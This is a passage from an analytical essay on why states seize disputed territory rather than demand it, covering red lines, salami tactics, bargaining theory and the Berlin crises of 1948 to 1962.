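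It is harder to determine how many of the 123 failed, because Sechser did not report compliance separately for each issue. If territorial threats succeeded as often as threats in general, about 51 worked and 72 failed. If only the 13 cessions count as successes, 110 failed and the success rate was about 11 percent. That rate is too low, because Sechser's territorial category includes demands that an opponent withdraw troops from a disputed area, and a state can comply with those without ceding anything. His list and Altman's also end in different years.

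The general success rate of threats is lower under a stricter definition of success. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand before the challenger used any force, and found that just over 30 percent of threats succeeded. Their list of failed threats by nuclear-armed states includes several over land, such as China's 1965 demand that India withdraw from outposts in Kashmir and the Soviet Union's 1969 demand that China leave Zhenbao Island.

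Land grabs succeeded about half the time, if success means still holding the land when the dispute ended. Per attempt, they succeeded either much more often than threats or only slightly more often, depending on which estimate for threats is more accurate. When a land grab began the contest, it led to war more than a third of the time. Altman's data show that states have gained far more territory by seizing it than by making threats, but they are weaker evidence that a state choosing between the two would usually do better to seize.

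Challengers also choose the method to suit the target. A state may seize an empty island but demand a fortified city, so the two success rates partly reflect how hard the targets were. *Standoffs* describes a similar difficulty in comparing threats by nuclear and non-nuclear states. Only an experiment that assigned nuclear weapons at random could settle that question. Researchers can't run that experiment, nor can they randomly assign which territories states seize and which they demand.

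### Threats and seizures that nobody recorded

A strong state may not need to issue a threat, because its neighbor can see the army across the border and agree to a treaty that looks voluntary. Altman counted only publicly declared threats, so he would miss such a cession. Spain's surrender of Florida shows how much pressure can lie behind a treaty. Sechser notes that the standard conflict databases may omit the most successful threats, because a target that complies at once leaves no crisis to record. He found contemporary news coverage for more than 90 percent of his own episodes, so private threats may be underrepresented.

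Silent coercion probably narrows the gap without closing it. Closing it would require 99 hidden cessions in the 99 years of the published data, or one a year. In the preprint, the gap since 1945 is 74 cases in about 70 years, again roughly one a year. Historians could easily miss a secret threat, but they would notice the resulting transfer of territory, so they would have to have mistaken a coerced handover for a willing one every year for a century.

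Counting the land grabs missing from the record would widen the gap between how often states take land and how often they demand it. Newspapers may never report a patrol that moves a boundary marker a few hundred meters into a desert, and the government that lost the ground may prefer to keep quiet. Small seizures are the most likely to escape notice, and challengers now favor them.

### Is land a special case?

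Altman calls territory the best single issue for comparing the two methods. A state can demand an island or land troops on it, but it cannot seize many of the other things it wants from other states. Sechser found demands for policy changes in 99 of his episodes, demands about leadership in 23 and demands for reparations in 15. A government that wants its neighbor to lower a tariff or stop helping rebels needs the neighbor's cooperation, and soldiers can at most force the neighbor to give it.

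The ratio of 112 to 13 should therefore not be applied to conflict in general. It is a better guide to other disputes in which the challenger can produce the result alone and needs only inaction from its opponent. Egypt could take over the Suez Canal by decree in 1956 because the canal was already on its territory. In 1981 Syria moved anti-aircraft missiles into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, breaching an understanding with Israel, and they stayed there until Israel destroyed them during its invasion the following year.

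### Why a demand can be worse than a seizure

A demand warns the defender. An island without a garrison is tempting because a few dozen soldiers can take it before anyone reacts. If the challenger demands it first, the defender can send soldiers of its own, and the challenger then has to attack them or give up. Altman's finding that recent challengers prefer undefended places fits this explanation well. Surprise matters much less when the target is a large province that already has an army in it, and it does little to help a challenger keep what it has taken.

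The challenger also has to convince the defender that it is not bluffing. A bluffer can use the same words as a government that is ready to fight, so political scientists look for costly signals, which are actions a bluffer would be unwilling to take. A government can spend money on moving troops, or make a public threat that would embarrass it if it backed down. In Sechser's data, 81 of the 162 threats accompanied by a show of force succeeded, compared with 6 of the 48 without one. Democracies succeeded slightly less often than other states (40 percent against 42), even though public threats are supposed to bind their leaders more tightly because voters can punish them for backing down.

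These figures partly support the view that convincing signals are hard to find. Challengers made a show of force in more than three-quarters of the episodes, but even then half the threats failed. Challengers who mobilized presumably cared more about the outcome, which may also explain some of the difference. A challenger that mobilizes also gives up surprise, so the best way to make a demand believable spoils the chance of an easy seizure if the defender refuses.

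Military strength did not help much either. Challengers that outspent their targets militarily succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those that spent less. Sechser suggests that a target has more reason to stand firm against a powerful challenger because its own reputation is more at stake. A great power that takes one district can come back for another, which a weak neighbor may be unable to do. If so, the states that could most easily seize land will find it hardest to get a small concession by demanding it.

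### What the defender risks by refusing

Suppose a challenger demands a strip of land worth 10 to the defender and threatens to seize it if the defender refuses. A seizure would do additional damage worth 1 to the defender. The defender loses 10 if it yields. It loses 11 if it refuses and the threat is real, but nothing if it refuses and the challenger is bluffing. It should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance of a bluff is greater than 1 in 11.

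Now suppose the defender would lose 5 more in reputation by openly handing over the strip than by having it seized. It then loses 15 by yielding and at most 11 by refusing, so it should refuse even if it is certain that the challenger will carry out the threat.

This helps explain why a state might lose by seizure land it would never have conceded. Sechser cites Robert Art, who argues that the humiliation of complying makes compellent threats harder to accept, and Barry Posen, who argues that complying invites further demands. A government that signs away a strip of land also has to defend its own decision, whereas it can blame the challenger if the land is taken by surprise.

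The challenger could threaten something worse than the seizure. If refusing means a war in which the defender loses 90 as well as the strip, the defender should yield unless it sees a large chance of a bluff, about 85 percent in the version that includes damage to reputation. But it may well see one, since such a large war would be a strange way to get a strip worth 10. A believable threat, in proportion to the prize, is therefore easy to refuse, and raising it to all-out war makes it more frightening but hard to believe. Hitler's threats of war in 1938 were believable because he really might have started one.

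The argument works best for small pieces of land that the challenger could take with little violence. It does not explain why threats over larger territory also became less successful, and it assumes that the defender can fight a limited battle without it escalating.

### What a demand reveals

A defender might also take a demand as evidence of weakness, because a challenger willing to seize the land could do so without asking. Suppose that half of all challengers are willing to seize a certain kind of territory and half are not. If all of them make a demand first, the defender learns nothing from the demand, and the chance that the threat is real is 1/2. But if four-fifths of the willing ones seize the land without making a demand, then out of 100 challengers, only 10 willing ones make demands, along with 50 bluffers. The chance that any given threat is real falls to 1/6.

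The pattern can sustain itself. As defenders learn to dismiss demands, serious challengers stop making them, which gives defenders more reason to dismiss those that remain. However, a challenger willing to fight might still prefer to ask first, since asking sometimes makes fighting unnecessary. Targets also comply in full with 41 percent of demands, which would be unlikely if demands generally looked weak. The explanation is more plausible for an unguarded islet, where seizure is an obvious alternative to asking, than for territory the challenger could take only by a major war.

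### After the seizure, the defender has to ask

After a seizure, the defender must compel the other state to withdraw, though how much harder this is than deterrence remains uncertain. Sechser found that compellent threats worked 41 percent of the time. He compared this with two studies of deterrence, which found that threats to protect another state worked 59 and 50 percent of the time. He considers the comparison tentative because states issue the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

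Onishi searched the 104 threats since 1946 in Sechser's collection for attempts to undo a fait accompli, in which one state had already changed the situation and another threatened force to reverse the change. He found ten. Only the American threat over the missiles in Cuba succeeded, and President Kennedy's government accepted a Soviet proposal that included removing American missiles from Turkey. The other nine threats failed, and all nine cases led to fighting.

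Onishi traced the failures partly to the beliefs that had encouraged the seizure. The challenger had acted because it thought the other side would not fight or could not win, and it kept believing this after the threats began. Before nationalizing the Suez Canal in 1956, Nasser had worked out why Britain and France would not attack. When they issued an ultimatum, he took it for a bluff meant to help Israel's attack, and he was astonished when their forces attacked too.

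But in six of the nine failures, the loser then restored the earlier situation by force. In one of the other three, Egypt kept the Suez Canal, and in another, Israel kept the Sinai Peninsula despite an Egyptian campaign of attrition. The third began in 1965, when Pakistan occupied Kanjarkot in the Rann of Kutch, a marsh that India also claimed. India demanded a withdrawal and the two armies fought. Pakistan pulled out under a ceasefire that Britain arranged, and arbitrators later awarded it the northern part of the marsh, including Kanjarkot.

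Ten cases are not many, and Onishi's method selects difficult ones. A defender with no hope of regaining its territory may never make a threat, and a challenger that is easily deterred may never have seized any. Still, one success in ten is far below the usual rate. A challenger that can take something easily usually has little to fear from a threat alone, though it may have much to fear from the action that follows.

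### Tarar's two routes to a seizure

These explanations don't show why the two sides fail to make a deal instead. If both can foresee that the challenger will take a strip of land, the defender could hand over a slightly smaller one and avoid the seizure. Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) models this problem and identifies two obstacles to such a deal.

One reason states take land rather than demand it is that the defender does not know how much the challenger would lose by seizing it. Suppose the challenger could seize land worth 30 but would suffer losses of either 5 or 25 in doing so. It would settle for land worth 25 if its losses would be low and for land worth only 5 if they would be high. Offering 25 would prevent a seizure in either case, while offering 5 would prevent one only if the challenger's losses would be high. If the two possibilities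 are equally likely, the defender does better to offer 5, because it then gives up an average of 17.5, halfway between 5 and 30. But half the time it will lose 30 to a seizure that the larger offer would have prevented. The challenger cannot solve the problem by saying that its losses would be low, because it would say so in either case.

The other obstacle is the advantage of striking first, which can prevent a deal even when neither side is uncertain. Suppose a surprise seizure would leave the challenger 30 better off after its losses and the defender 40 worse off, including damage. Both would prefer a peaceful transfer worth 35. But if the challenger opens negotiations, the defender can reinforce the border, and a seizure would then gain the challenger only 10. The defender would then have no reason to offer 35, and it cannot credibly promise in advance to leave the border unguarded, so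 the challenger does better to seize the territory without negotiating first.

Tarar's model formalizes the advantages of surprise and the difficulty of proving a threat, but Onishi observes that it includes no empirical test. The first-strike mechanism best fits a place that is open to attack now but would be easy to defend with a little warning. Uncertainty about costs could apply almost anywhere, so it is harder to check against the cases.

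### Seizing land to be seen seizing it

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, doubt that the challenger usually wants the land, which all of the explanations so far assume. Neither the material value of disputed territory nor the ethnicity of its residents does much to explain which disputes have escalated since 1945. They argue that the people responsible more often seize territory to be seen seizing it. Military officers in particular may do it to win promotion or political office, especially where the armed forces have strong political influence.

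This would explain why states risk war over places with hardly any inhabitants. It would also explain why officers might prefer seizing land to demanding it, since an ambitious colonel gets credit for capturing a hill but not for a transfer negotiated by a diplomat. The theory is less helpful where a civilian government planned the operation, as in Russia's annexation of Crimea, or where the territory has obvious military value.

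Political leaders may also seize land for domestic reasons. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, models a government that its domestic opposition may overthrow. The government may seize land that both it and the opposition value, or a smaller amount of land that only the opposition values, if the downsides are not too great. A government that faces a high risk of overthrow and has poor information attempts grabs that are more likely to escalate. In the dissertation's statistical tests, domestic turbulence is associated with land grabs, and its case studies include the 1963 Sand War between Morocco and Algeria.

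The two theories differ on who takes the initiative, and both could be right about different cases. Both also imply that a defender may not be able to prevent a seizure by quietly offering the land, since a leader who needs to be seen taking something may not want the offer, and that land of little value may still be seized.

### What this means for the bargaining theory of war

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the leading modern explanation of why states fight. It starts from the fact that war destroys things, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The challenger has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 10 from the war's destruction, whoever wins. Fighting is worth 50 to the challenger and 30 to the defender. Any settlement that gives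 the challenger between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as a war would.

Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find such a settlement. His main answers were that each side has private information about its strength and determination and a reason to exaggerate both, and that states may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Many later models put these ideas into a simple sequence in which one side makes a demand and the other accepts it or fights.

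Altman argues that his findings matter for theories of coercive bargaining. Much of the evidence on crises also fits poorly with the idea that states make demands before using force. Of 1,881 militarized disputes between 1918 and 2001 in one standard database, only 124 matched episodes in Sechser's collection of compellent threats. In a second database, limited to more serious crises, 117 of 435 did. Many of the remaining disputes were minor incidents such as airspace violations, but some were large surprise attacks made without a prior demand.

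Fearon's basic result still holds, because a land grab that the defender accepts is also a settlement, even if nobody signs anything. In the example, the defender would rather let the challenger keep up to 70 than fight, whether the challenger got it by asking or by sending troops. Fearon's two main explanations for war also reappear in Tarar's model, as uncertainty about the cost of a seizure and the inability to promise not to reinforce a border.

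If challengers mostly gain territory without making demands, the main uncertainty before a crisis is often how much the defender will tolerate, rather than whether the challenger means what it says. Suppose the most a defender will tolerate losing is equally likely to be 10 or 30 units of territory. A challenger that demands 30 and is refused can lower its demand to 10, but one that seizes 30 has to withdraw its troops publicly to correct the same mistake, and by then the defender may already be shooting. Research on how challengers make threats believable is less relevant to this situation than research on how defenders make clear what they will fight for.

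Altman and Lee's argument about officers raises a more basic problem for bargaining models, which usually treat each state as a single decision-maker that wants the disputed object. A settlement that leaves both governments better off than war might not satisfy a colonel who wants a promotion, and he may be the one who decides whether to cross the border.

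## Red lines and their weak points

A defender can try to prevent small seizures by making clear beforehand what it will fight over. Such a limit, stated or only understood, is called a red line. The phrase seems to have acquired this meaning in the 1970s, according to Wittner's *Whose Red Lines?*, which calls a red line an implicit threat.

A red line has three parts: the conduct the defender forbids, a way to tell whether the challenger has done it, and the response the defender promises if so. In August 2012, for example, President Barack Obama said that his red line in the Syrian civil war was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized." Intelligence agencies and United Nations inspectors would have to establish whether this forbidden conduct had occurred. The response was the vaguest part, since Obama said only that there would be "enormous consequences" and that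 his calculus would change.

A red line contains an assurance as well as a threat. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he believes he will not be shot if he stops. By forbidding one action, a defender therefore implies that it will tolerate others, or at least respond to them differently. This gives the challenger a reason to look for actions the line does not cover.

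### Advancing without attacking

Most scholars have described international crises as tests of resolve. As ISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security, summarizes this view, states try to make their threats credible, often by deliberately letting the danger of war grow (brinkmanship). The state less willing to run that risk backs down.

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) describes a crisis as a contest in which one side sets red lines and the other tries to gain ground without crossing them. Both sides usually avoid openly firing on each other's forces. A side may win simply because it found a move that its opponent could not answer without shooting, even if it was no more resolute than that opponent.

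In his 2018 talk, Altman applied this way of thinking to the Senkakus, a group of uninhabited islands that Japan controls and China claims. If China occupied the largest island, Japan would seem to have to attack or give in. Altman suggested that Japan could instead occupy the smaller islands that were still empty, leaving China to decide whether to shoot. An adviser who thought only about resolve might miss this option, because Japan would not first have to convince China that it was ready to fight.

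The two views overlap, since a challenger who finds a gap in a red line still has to guess how the defender will react. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) treat the opening moves of a crisis as signals about each side's red lines. They find some indication that crises are most volatile at the start, when each side is often unsure of the other's limits.

### Four weaknesses

Altman's theory is that faits accomplis are most likely where a red line is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. These weaknesses are matters of degree, and one line can have several at once.

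A red line is arbitrary if conduct just beyond it differs little from conduct just short of it. According to Brewer and Nephew in *The new red line on Iran will fail*, the Trump administration indicated in 2019 that Iran must not shorten the one year it would need to make enough material for a bomb. It is hard to see why a war should start because that time fell from twelve months to eleven.

A line is imprecise if the parties cannot tell where it runs. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration was committed to defending Taiwan. It said it might also respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese coast, if the attack looked like part of, or a prelude to, an assault on Taiwan. Schelling observed that this allowed China to design an attack that would visibly stop at Quemoy.

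An incomplete red line lets the challenger get much the same result by other means. Obama's line in Syria covered chemical weapons, but by the spring of 2013 conventional weapons had killed more than 70,000 people there in two years, according to United Nations figures cited in a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2013).

A line is unverifiable if the defender cannot reliably tell when the challenger has crossed it. *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller 2021) estimated that Iran would need a year or two to build a nuclear weapon that a missile could carry. Inspectors did not track that work, so a ban on building a weapon would have been hard to enforce in time.

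Correcting one weakness in a red line can introduce another. Obama said that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, while the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that it must not have the capability to build one. The political scientists Hymans and Gratias argue that Netanyahu's position treats a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium as practically a bomb. Such a line is easier to verify because inspectors can weigh uranium, but any particular weight is somewhat arbitrary, and the line is incomplete if Iran can enrich uranium at a secret site. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University considered a secret effort more likely than an open dash for a bomb, and argued for protecting inspectors' access instead of setting "arbitrary breakout timelines."

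An arbitrary limit can still hold for a time. After Netanyahu drew his red line at the United Nations in September 2012, Iran kept its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent below the roughly 250 kilograms that Israel treated as the limit, partly by converting some of it for use as reactor fuel. Iran may have had other reasons for staying below that amount.

### Gray areas on the map

A gray area is conduct or territory that a red line does not clearly cover. Altman looked for two kinds of geographical gray area in his data on land grabs: islands lying awkwardly between the main territories of two states, and stretches of border whose position is unclear. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted one or the other. He also found that seizing such places was less likely to provoke a war.

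An agreed land border works as a red line even if neither government has declared it one, because both know that sending troops across it is an invasion. Where the border is disputed, the challenger can say that its troops never left its own territory.

The two-thirds figure fits the theory well, but some of the pattern probably comes from where disputes arise. Gray areas make up a small share of the world's territory, but they may make up a larger share of the places a challenger might seize. A state is probably more likely to seize land that it already claims, and rival claims often concern islands and unclear borders. Many small islands also lack a garrison, which makes them easier to take however clear the line is.

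### Clear lines that failed, and lines that moved

A red line with none of the four weaknesses can still fail if the challenger does not believe the threat behind it. In October 1950, during the Korean War, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line of latitude that had divided Korea. The parallel was clearly marked on maps, and an army could not cross it unnoticed. Officials in Washington discounted the warning, the troops crossed, and China entered the war. The older view that resolve decides crises explains this case better than Altman's does.

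In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) criticizes early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb for focusing too much on where to set a red line and too little on Iran's goals. His target was policy, but the objection also applies to Altman's theory. A government determined to get a bomb will look for a way around almost any line, while one with limited aims may not exploit even an obvious gap. A line's weaknesses may therefore explain how a challenger advances better than they explain whether it will.

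The former British diplomat Nigel Gould-Davies doubts that most red lines are fixed enough to study in this way. He calls the phrase a bad metaphor, because what states say, and even believe, they will not accept can change quickly. Russia's warnings against Western support for Ukraine are an example. Responsible Statecraft describes a cartoon in the newspaper *Pravda* that mocked the Kremlin by showing a tangle of Russian red lines that the West had crossed since 2014 and the Kremlin had done little to enforce.

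Altman could reply that a line which moves under pressure was imprecise to begin with, but this would make the theory very hard to refute, because almost any line looks weak after someone has crossed it. A fair test has to judge how precise a line is before anyone crosses it. His data on islands and borders come closer to this than his case studies of the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, because a researcher can see from a map that an island lies between two countries without knowing who later seized it.

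### Natural stopping places

Schelling explained why some lines hold even though no court or treaty enforces them. Enemies at war can rarely negotiate detailed rules, so each has to guess where the other will stop. They are most likely to settle on a limit that both would choose without discussion. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* quotes his earlier book, which describes an outcome that can last as "a point from which neither expects the other to retreat."

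Schelling's best examples come from passages of *Arms and Influence* collected in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). A rule of "no gas" avoids the questions that a rule allowing some gas would raise about how much, where and against whom. Germany and Britain did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War, though each had plenty of it. With nuclear weapons, too, everybody understands the difference between none and one, but if ten are acceptable, it is hard to say why eleven are not.

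Places can work in the same way. American aircraft in the Korean War did not bomb across the Yalu, which was doubly easy to recognize because it was both a river and the Chinese border. Schelling thought these thresholds were basically matters of belief. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than a large load of ordinary explosives, but if both sides expect the war to become more dangerous once someone uses one, both have a reason to hold back. Observing a limit also strengthens it. President Lyndon Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had used an atomic weapon against another for nineteen years, and Schelling remarked that those nineteen years were part of the reason no nation had done so.

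A defender who gives up a natural line may have trouble drawing another. Schelling imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union have California and then going to war over Texas. The Soviets, he wrote, "could sue for breach of promise," because the Americans had in effect told them they could have Texas too. A stand at the Mississippi would be slightly more believable than one anywhere else nearby, since the river is at least a landmark.

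A natural red line may be unfair. The Carnegie commentary called the distinction between chemical and conventional killing arbitrary and morally questionable, given how many people conventional weapons had killed. The distinction was hardly arbitrary in Altman's sense, because everyone could recognize it. The nearest natural line may also lie well beyond the point where the defender would like the challenger to stop.

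### How exact should a line be?

If a red line is exact, a challenger knows how far it can go. According to Brewer and Miller, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent in December 2021, while nuclear weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. An American red line at 90 percent would have let Iran do nearly all the enrichment work for a weapon without crossing it.

A vague line gives the challenger no obvious place to stop. In April 2021 Vladimir Putin warned other countries not to cross Russia's red line and added, "Where it will be drawn, we will decide ourselves in each specific case." But a government that keeps this freedom can also use it to do nothing, which makes its warnings easier to doubt.

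A numerical example shows how a vague red line can both help and endanger the defender. Suppose the defender will fight if it loses more than 30. If it announces this limit, the challenger can safely take 30. If it doesn't, the challenger may think the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50. Suppose also that a challenger that crosses the limit loses everything it has taken and suffers harm worth 40 from the fighting. It then does best to stop at 10, because going further adds more risk than gain. If the harm from fighting is only 10, it does best to take 20, even though it estimates a one-in-four chance of crossing the limit. In both cases the defender loses less than the 30 it would have lost by announcing its limit. But if its real limit had been 15, the challenger that took 20 would have started a war by mistake.

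A vague red line helps the defender only if crossing it by mistake would be dangerous for the challenger. A challenger who advances by deniable probes can find the limit at little risk and keep everything short of it, so the vagueness gives the defender no advantage.

A defender can be exact about the forbidden conduct but vague about the response. The North Atlantic Treaty states that an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, but each member has to take only "such action as it deems necessary." Data on threats of economic sanctions from 1971 to 2000, collected by the political scientists Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev, give some support to this combination. Of these threats, 74 percent were specific about the demand, and they succeeded more often than the rest. Only 47 percent were specific about the consequences. Governments may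 be more specific when they ask for something modest, so clarity itself may not explain the higher success rate.

Being vague about the response also gives the defender more choices if the challenger crosses the line. *When Redlines Fail* (Altman and Powers 2022), written while Russia was massing troops on Ukraine's border, advised against abandoning red lines but warned that an adversary can ignore them. Obama faced this problem in August 2013, when a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds. He threatened air strikes, then called them off when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Syria surrendered most of its stockpile, though it later carried out more chemical attacks. Because Obama had never promised a particular response, he could accept the deal without breaking his word, but many people still concluded that the threat had been empty.

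### A limit on each step or on the total

An exact and verifiable line can still fail against salami tactics if it applies to each step separately. Suppose the defender will respond to any single loss above 10, and the challenger takes 9 at a time. No step crosses the line, so if the whole object is worth 100, as in the ten-slice example, the challenger has all of it by the twelfth step. A cumulative threshold instead limits the total taken since a fixed starting point. If that limit is 30, the fourth step crosses it.

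| Step | Taken in this step | Total taken | Limit of 10 per step | Limit of 30 on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | Within | Within |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | Within | Within |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | Within | Within |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | Within | Crossed |

A careful challenger would take only 3 on the fourth step and stop at 30. The defender has in effect conceded 30 to protect the other 70.

States have seldom taken land from the same neighbor through repeated seizures in peacetime. Altman's data since 1918 contain only about seven sets of cases that look like salami slicing, including Germany's gains in the 1930s, the Chinese-Indian border around 1959 to 1962, and the Spratly Islands. So there is little direct evidence on how well a cumulative threshold for territory would work.

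The two sides need to agree on when to start counting the challenger's gains. If the count restarts every year, a limit of 30 becomes an allowance of 30 a year, and the challenger has everything in the fourth year. A ceasefire can restart the count by accident if it accepts the latest positions as the new status quo. The sides must also agree on whether a step back reduces the total. Schelling gives the example of a child at the water's edge who wades deeper while arguing that he is going back and forth and so "it all averages out."

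Someone also has to keep a record that both sides accept. If the defender has excused two of the four steps in the table as accidents, its official count is 18, but it has actually lost 36. It will have trouble adding the excused steps to the count later.

Adding up different kinds of steps requires a common unit, and there may not be an obvious one. RAND describes how Russia, China and Iran have stretched American thresholds for major war by measures ranging from negotiation to assassination and the use of special forces. Nobody has a standard way to weigh an assassination against a naval patrol. Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for a bomb, is one attempt at a common unit. More centrifuges, a larger stock and higher enrichment all shorten it, so it combines all three in a single number, though it leaves out weapon design and secret plants. By December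 2021 Brewer and Miller put breakout time at probably about a month, down from the year that the Trump administration had said must not shrink. The United States had not attacked the program in response, so having a number to watch was not enough to enforce the limit.

The response has to be worth carrying out even when the step that crosses the line is trivial. Suppose the challenger has taken 29 and now takes another 2. The defender would lose 15 by resisting, far more than the 2, but still has 69 to protect. Resisting is worthwhile if it would end the campaign and the defender sees more than about a 19 percent chance that the challenger would otherwise take the rest. But if resisting would save only the 2, the defender should let the step pass, and a challenger who knows this has no reason to respect the threshold.

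The defender can impose smaller penalties at 10 and 20, so that the final response at 30 is a smaller step up and easier to carry out. It should also announce how much it will tolerate in total, because a challenger who doesn't know the limit may pass it without meaning to.

A threshold at a landmark, such as a river or the first inhabited town, would make even a small crossing look important. Zero is the most recognizable limit, which is why "no gas" is such a simple rule. At a border, though, a limit of zero would oblige the defender to respond even if only a few drunken soldiers wandered across.

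## Small steps around Berlin, 1948 to 1962

After the Second World War the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a sector of Berlin. The city lay about a hundred miles inside the Soviet zone of Germany, which became East Germany in 1949, so Soviet forces could close the routes the three Western garrisons depended on. In 1945 the four powers had agreed on three air corridors, each 23 miles wide according to *Three Berlin Crises*, from OLLI at George Mason University. Officers from all four countries sat in the Berlin Air Safety Center and notified one another of their flights. The West had no formal agreement for roads and railways. The Soviets allowed ten trains a day on one line, according to Military Wiki's *Berlin blockade*, and Western leaders assumed this limit was temporary.

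The red line protecting Western access to Berlin was fairly precise in the air but incomplete on the ground. The Soviet and East German governments tested it in both places between 1948 and 1962.

### From train inspections to a blockade

According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, newspapers licensed by the Soviets began reporting in March 1948 that bandits and "subversive and terrorist elements" were exploiting lax travel rules. On March 30 the Soviets announced "supplementary regulations" for Western travel, which would take effect two days later. Soviet guards would board military trains to check passengers and baggage. The step was small, but it would have given the Soviets a say over who could travel to the Western garrisons.

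General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, refused the inspections and sent a test train with armed guards. The Soviets switched it onto a siding without attacking it, and it sat there for several days before backing out. The guards could have opened fire, but only on railwaymen and sentries who were not shooting at them. Clay instead supplied his garrison by air for a few days. On April 5 a Soviet fighter collided with a British airliner near the Gatow airfield, killing fifteen people.

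In June the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones and then in their sectors of Berlin. By June 24 the Soviets had stopped all road, rail and barge traffic to the city's western half, which had about a month's supply of food and coal. According to *Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie* (Trauschweizer, 2006), Clay first called for a military response, then withdrew the proposal and asked for an airlift. An armed column on the autobahn could have been stopped like the test train, and would then have had to shoot its way through a roadblock. Transport aircraft could fly in without Soviet cooperation, and the Soviets could stop them only by shooting them down. This left Moscow with what Schelling called the "last clear chance" to avoid a war.

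The Soviets tried lesser measures in the air. Downs (1948), a CBS correspondent in Berlin, reported in *Unconfirmed Reports Draw Protests* that on September 25 the Soviets announced formation flights across all three corridors, and that the British protested the flights as a danger to the airlift. Five days later, Downs (1948) reported in *Soviet Maneuvers Near the Berlin Airlift Corridor* that Soviet fighters had buzzed two American cargo planes. The Soviets had not answered the American protest, but there were no incidents the next day. Accidents killed 39 Britons and 31 Americans during the airlift, but the Soviets never shot down a transport.

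### Was the blockade a fait accompli?

The blockade, one of Altman's two case studies, fits his view of crises well. The Soviets closed the routes that no agreement protected but left the air corridors open. The Western powers then supplied the city through those corridors without firing, so neither side had to prove that it wanted a war.

The airlift still depended on resolve, because it could work only if Soviet leaders believed that shooting down transports would lead to a war they did not want. In July the United States sent B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to bases in Britain. The bombers helped make that belief plausible, although the ones sent were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

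The blockade was both a fait accompli and coercion. The Soviets closed the ground routes without asking, leaving the West to accept the closure or fight. But the closure was of little use to Moscow by itself. In August Stalin told the Western ambassadors that he would lift the restrictions if the Soviet zone's currency replaced the new Western one in Berlin. He also wanted their governments to postpone plans for a West German state. Only those governments could make these concessions, so he threatened the city with hunger to pressure them.

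The airlift defeated the Soviet coercion by keeping the city supplied, but the roads stayed closed until the Soviets reopened them on May 12, 1949. By then the blockade had lasted ten and a half months, and the Western powers had also cut off trade with the Soviet zone.

### The threat that Khrushchev did not carry out

In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made an open demand instead, a textbook case of compellence. He gave the Western powers six months to agree that West Berlin should become a demilitarized "free city." If they refused, he threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and give it control of the access routes.

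Khrushchev's threatened penalty, giving East German guards control of the checkpoints, would itself have been a fait accompli. The Western governments would then have had to deal with a state they did not recognize or force their way past its guards. Khrushchev could have made the change without warning, but he announced it, which gave the West time to prepare. AlliiertenMuseum's *The Second Berlin Crisis 1958 to 1962* records that the Western powers set up a planning staff for Berlin emergencies, code-named Live Oak, in April 1959.

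The deadline passed during a conference of foreign ministers in Geneva. When the conference failed to give Khrushchev what he wanted, he told the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, that a year or more's delay "isn't a key issue for us." The CIA historian Steury quotes the remark in *Bitter Measures*. When Khrushchev met President Kennedy at Vienna in June 1961, he threatened to sign the treaty in December, but he let that deadline pass too. American intelligence officials had concluded before Vienna that he was too unsure of the Western response to act.

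The threats also hurt East Germany, the state they were meant to help. Its citizens could still walk into West Berlin and fly on to West Germany, and each rise in tension encouraged more of them to go. More than 30,000 left in July 1961 alone.

### Visa stamps, flags and a convoy

While the ultimatum was in place, East German officials pressed for recognition in smaller ways. Kempton Jenkins, an American diplomat in Berlin from 1958 to 1960, called these "salami tactics" in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive. East German officers began to replace Soviet ones at checkpoints. Guards tried to stamp East German visas into Western passports. East Berlin ran the elevated railway throughout the city, and its trains entered the western sectors carrying East German flags. The Americans stopped the trains to take the flags down.

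The flags were faits accomplis, since the East Germans could put them up on their own. Stamping a visa was a very small act of coercion, because it required an American to hand over his passport. The diplomats refused. As a compromise, Washington told them to hold their passports up to the car window, where a guard could look at them but not stamp them. Jenkins and his colleagues disliked even that, because they "never wanted to give them an inch."

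The most serious incident in his account began when East German guards tried to take over a six-truck American convoy on the autobahn. The soldiers stayed in their trucks for hours while the guards stood on the running boards, and neither side used force. The soldiers could not stay there indefinitely, if only because they needed a toilet. The American commander in Berlin gave the Soviets two hours to release the trucks and assembled his tanks, loaded with live ammunition, to drive down the autobahn. The Soviets let the convoy go.

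Jenkins told this story more than thirty years later, and his dates are unreliable. For example, he dates Ulbricht's speech of October 1958 a year too late. He is a better witness to how the mission in Berlin understood these episodes than to their sequence or to who in Moscow or East Berlin had ordered them.

### August 13, 1961: a wall on the eastern side

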